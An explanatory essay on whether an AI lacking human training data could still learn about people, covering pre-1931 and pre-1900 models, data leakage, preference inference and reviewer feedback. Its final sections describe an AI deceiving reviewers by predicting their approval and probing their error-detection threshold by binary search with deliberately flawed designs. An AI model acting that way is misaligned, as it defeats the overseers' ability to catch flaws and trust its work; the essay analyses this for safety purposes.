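*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which is smaller still, was trained on text from before 1900.

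#### Can they reach later discoveries?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests for the helicopter and Turing's 1936 paper on computing, but their announcement gives no results.

Researchers tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text, which predates digital computers, could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. One model, talkie, was shown a function that encrypts a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decryption function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation. But all the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on modern text did far better.

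Hla gave GPT-1900 special training in reasoning about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. His notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, report that it scored 0.58 on his own physics test and that a later version did better. However, someone who knew the history had picked out the important observations and presented them as contradictions, whereas physicists at the time had to find them among many results that turned out not to matter.

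*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a much smaller model trained only on texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves. The researchers say this does not show that the model could reason its way to a sun-centred system, and they suspect it was too small to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences.

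The theoretical paper *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that a model's capacity for discovery depends on the facts that appear only once in its training data. It uses the Good–Turing rule, which estimates how much remains unseen from the number of things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and eight are the only examples of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 8%. The paper also concludes that a model's plausible conjectures will include both discoveries and falsehoods. An AI that guessed at human psychology would also get some things wrong, and would need observations of people to find out which guesses were right.

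#### What leaks in

These projects also show how hard it is to keep information out of training data. Talkie's data was supposed to end in 1930, but the model had still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and some details of the Second World War. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Modern programs for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. The standard GPT-1900 model was trained on some later text, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla made a stricter version.

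Filtering training data by date is simpler than removing everything about people, yet a date filter still let through information about a president from after the cutoff. A developer who wanted to exclude data on people would have to remove much subtler traces of them.

In another way, these models are almost the reverse of a domain-restricted AI. Their training data excludes later physics but describes people in novels, court records, parliamentary debates and etiquette manuals. If one of them discovered relativity, that would show that a reasoner with a language and a scientific tradition can extend its physics a few years beyond its sources. It would be only indirect evidence that a reasoner with physics and no human text could work out what people are like.

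### Working out what people want

Knowing how people behave is different from knowing what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed a way for a robot to infer what people want without watching anyone. Suppose someone tells a robot to go to a door but doesn't mention the vase on the shortest route. A person has been using the room for some time and the vase is intact, so the person has probably been walking around it.

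We can calculate how strong this evidence is. Suppose people who don't care about the vase would knock it over on half their trips across the room, while people who do care never would. The vase would survive ten trips with probability 1/1,024 if the person doesn't care about it, and with certainty if they do, so finding it intact provides 10 bits of evidence that they care. A vase in a far corner where nobody walks would survive in either case, so finding it intact would provide no evidence.

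The robot can make this inference only because it assumes that people act more or less according to their preferences. Shah and colleagues also gave it an accurate model of the room and a list of things the person might care about. If the robot had assumed that people try to break vases but always miss, the same intact vase would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

#### Why simplicity is not enough

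Preferring simpler assumptions is not enough to make a reasoner reject such an odd one, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018).

Take a person who can choose tea or coffee every evening and always chooses tea. Here are three explanations:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Prediction |
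|---|---|---|
| Tea | Always picks what they want most | Tea |
| Coffee | Always picks what they want least | Tea |
| Nothing in particular | Picks tea automatically | Tea |

Each evening's choice provides 0 bits of evidence between them, because all three predict tea with certainty. A thousand more evenings would not help.

Preferring simpler explanations does not help much either. In a computer program, the second explanation differs from the first by two minus signs, one that reverses the preferences and one that reverses the choice. The third needs only a description of the behaviour. The proof extends this to behaviour of any complexity. An explanation made up of goals and a way of choosing must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and the third explanation is hardly longer than that. A realistic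 account of someone's desires and mistakes is likely to be longer, because it also has to say which actions were mistakes.

People get around this problem by assuming that others are broadly like themselves. Someone who curses after dropping a cup probably did not mean to drop it. A domain-restricted AI would lack that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the AI could not derive it from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, so its developers would have to supply it.

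But the result does not protect people from manipulation. All three explanations correctly predict that the person will choose tea, and an AI that wanted to fool its reviewers would only need to predict what they will approve. It might therefore be able to deceive people before it knew enough to help them.

### What the experiments left in place

Sorted by the four kinds of background knowledge, the experiments compare as follows:

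| Case | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed city | Geometry of a globe | Kept | Known cities, their countries and foods | Distances and directions |
| Filtered models | Kept, except for one area of biology | Kept | English | None, or a summary of the relevant paper |
| Models with a cutoff year | Later physics missing | Kept | Life before the cutoff | None |
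| Vase in a room | How objects in the room behave | People act on their preferences | What people might care about | The present state of the room |

Every solver here had general knowledge of people, either from human text or because the researchers built it in, so none started with technical data alone.

### What contact with people would add

An AI whose training data contained nothing about humans would still soon learn about them if people then asked it questions and judged its answers. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries at most 1 bit, so a million verdicts during training could carry up to a million bits, more than twice what it takes to spell 20,000 five-letter words. The verdicts would reflect what reviewers like and what they miss, which is the part of human psychology that an AI would most need to know in order to mislead them.

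Feedback of this kind has already changed one of the historical models, talkie. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI, Claude, to judge talkie's answers during the last stages of training, and an earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out writing in the list format of modern web articles. It is unlikely to have learned this format from its training text, which dates from before 1931. Claude's job was only to rate how well talkie followed instructions, but its ratings also passed on its own habit of writing in lists.

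The verdicts can influence a design even if the AI never learns from them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that engineers who see a flawed design will reject it and adjust the system until they see one they like. If they keep one version in eight, each round adds 3 bits of selection, and ten rounds add 30. Some of that selection favours good designs, and some favours designs with flaws the engineers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure from an AI that models its reviewers, because it operates less often.

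An AI that could choose what to submit would learn faster, just as the Midway codebreakers learned more by provoking a message than by waiting for one. To find out how large an error has to be before reviewers notice it, the AI could submit a design with an error halfway up the possible range, then try a smaller error if they caught it or a larger one if they missed it, halving the remaining range each time. If the reviewers were perfectly consistent, seven submissions would locate the threshold to within 1% of the range. In practice, reviewers are inconsistent and might become suspicious after catching a few of the errors.

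Developers could limit what an AI learns by giving it fewer verdicts, but would then have less control over what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods might still work if an independent program provided the feedback instead of people. A program that checks mathematical proofs, for example, would reveal the rules of logic but nothing about a reviewer's patience. No such program could fully judge a transit system, because a good transit system has to suit its passengers.
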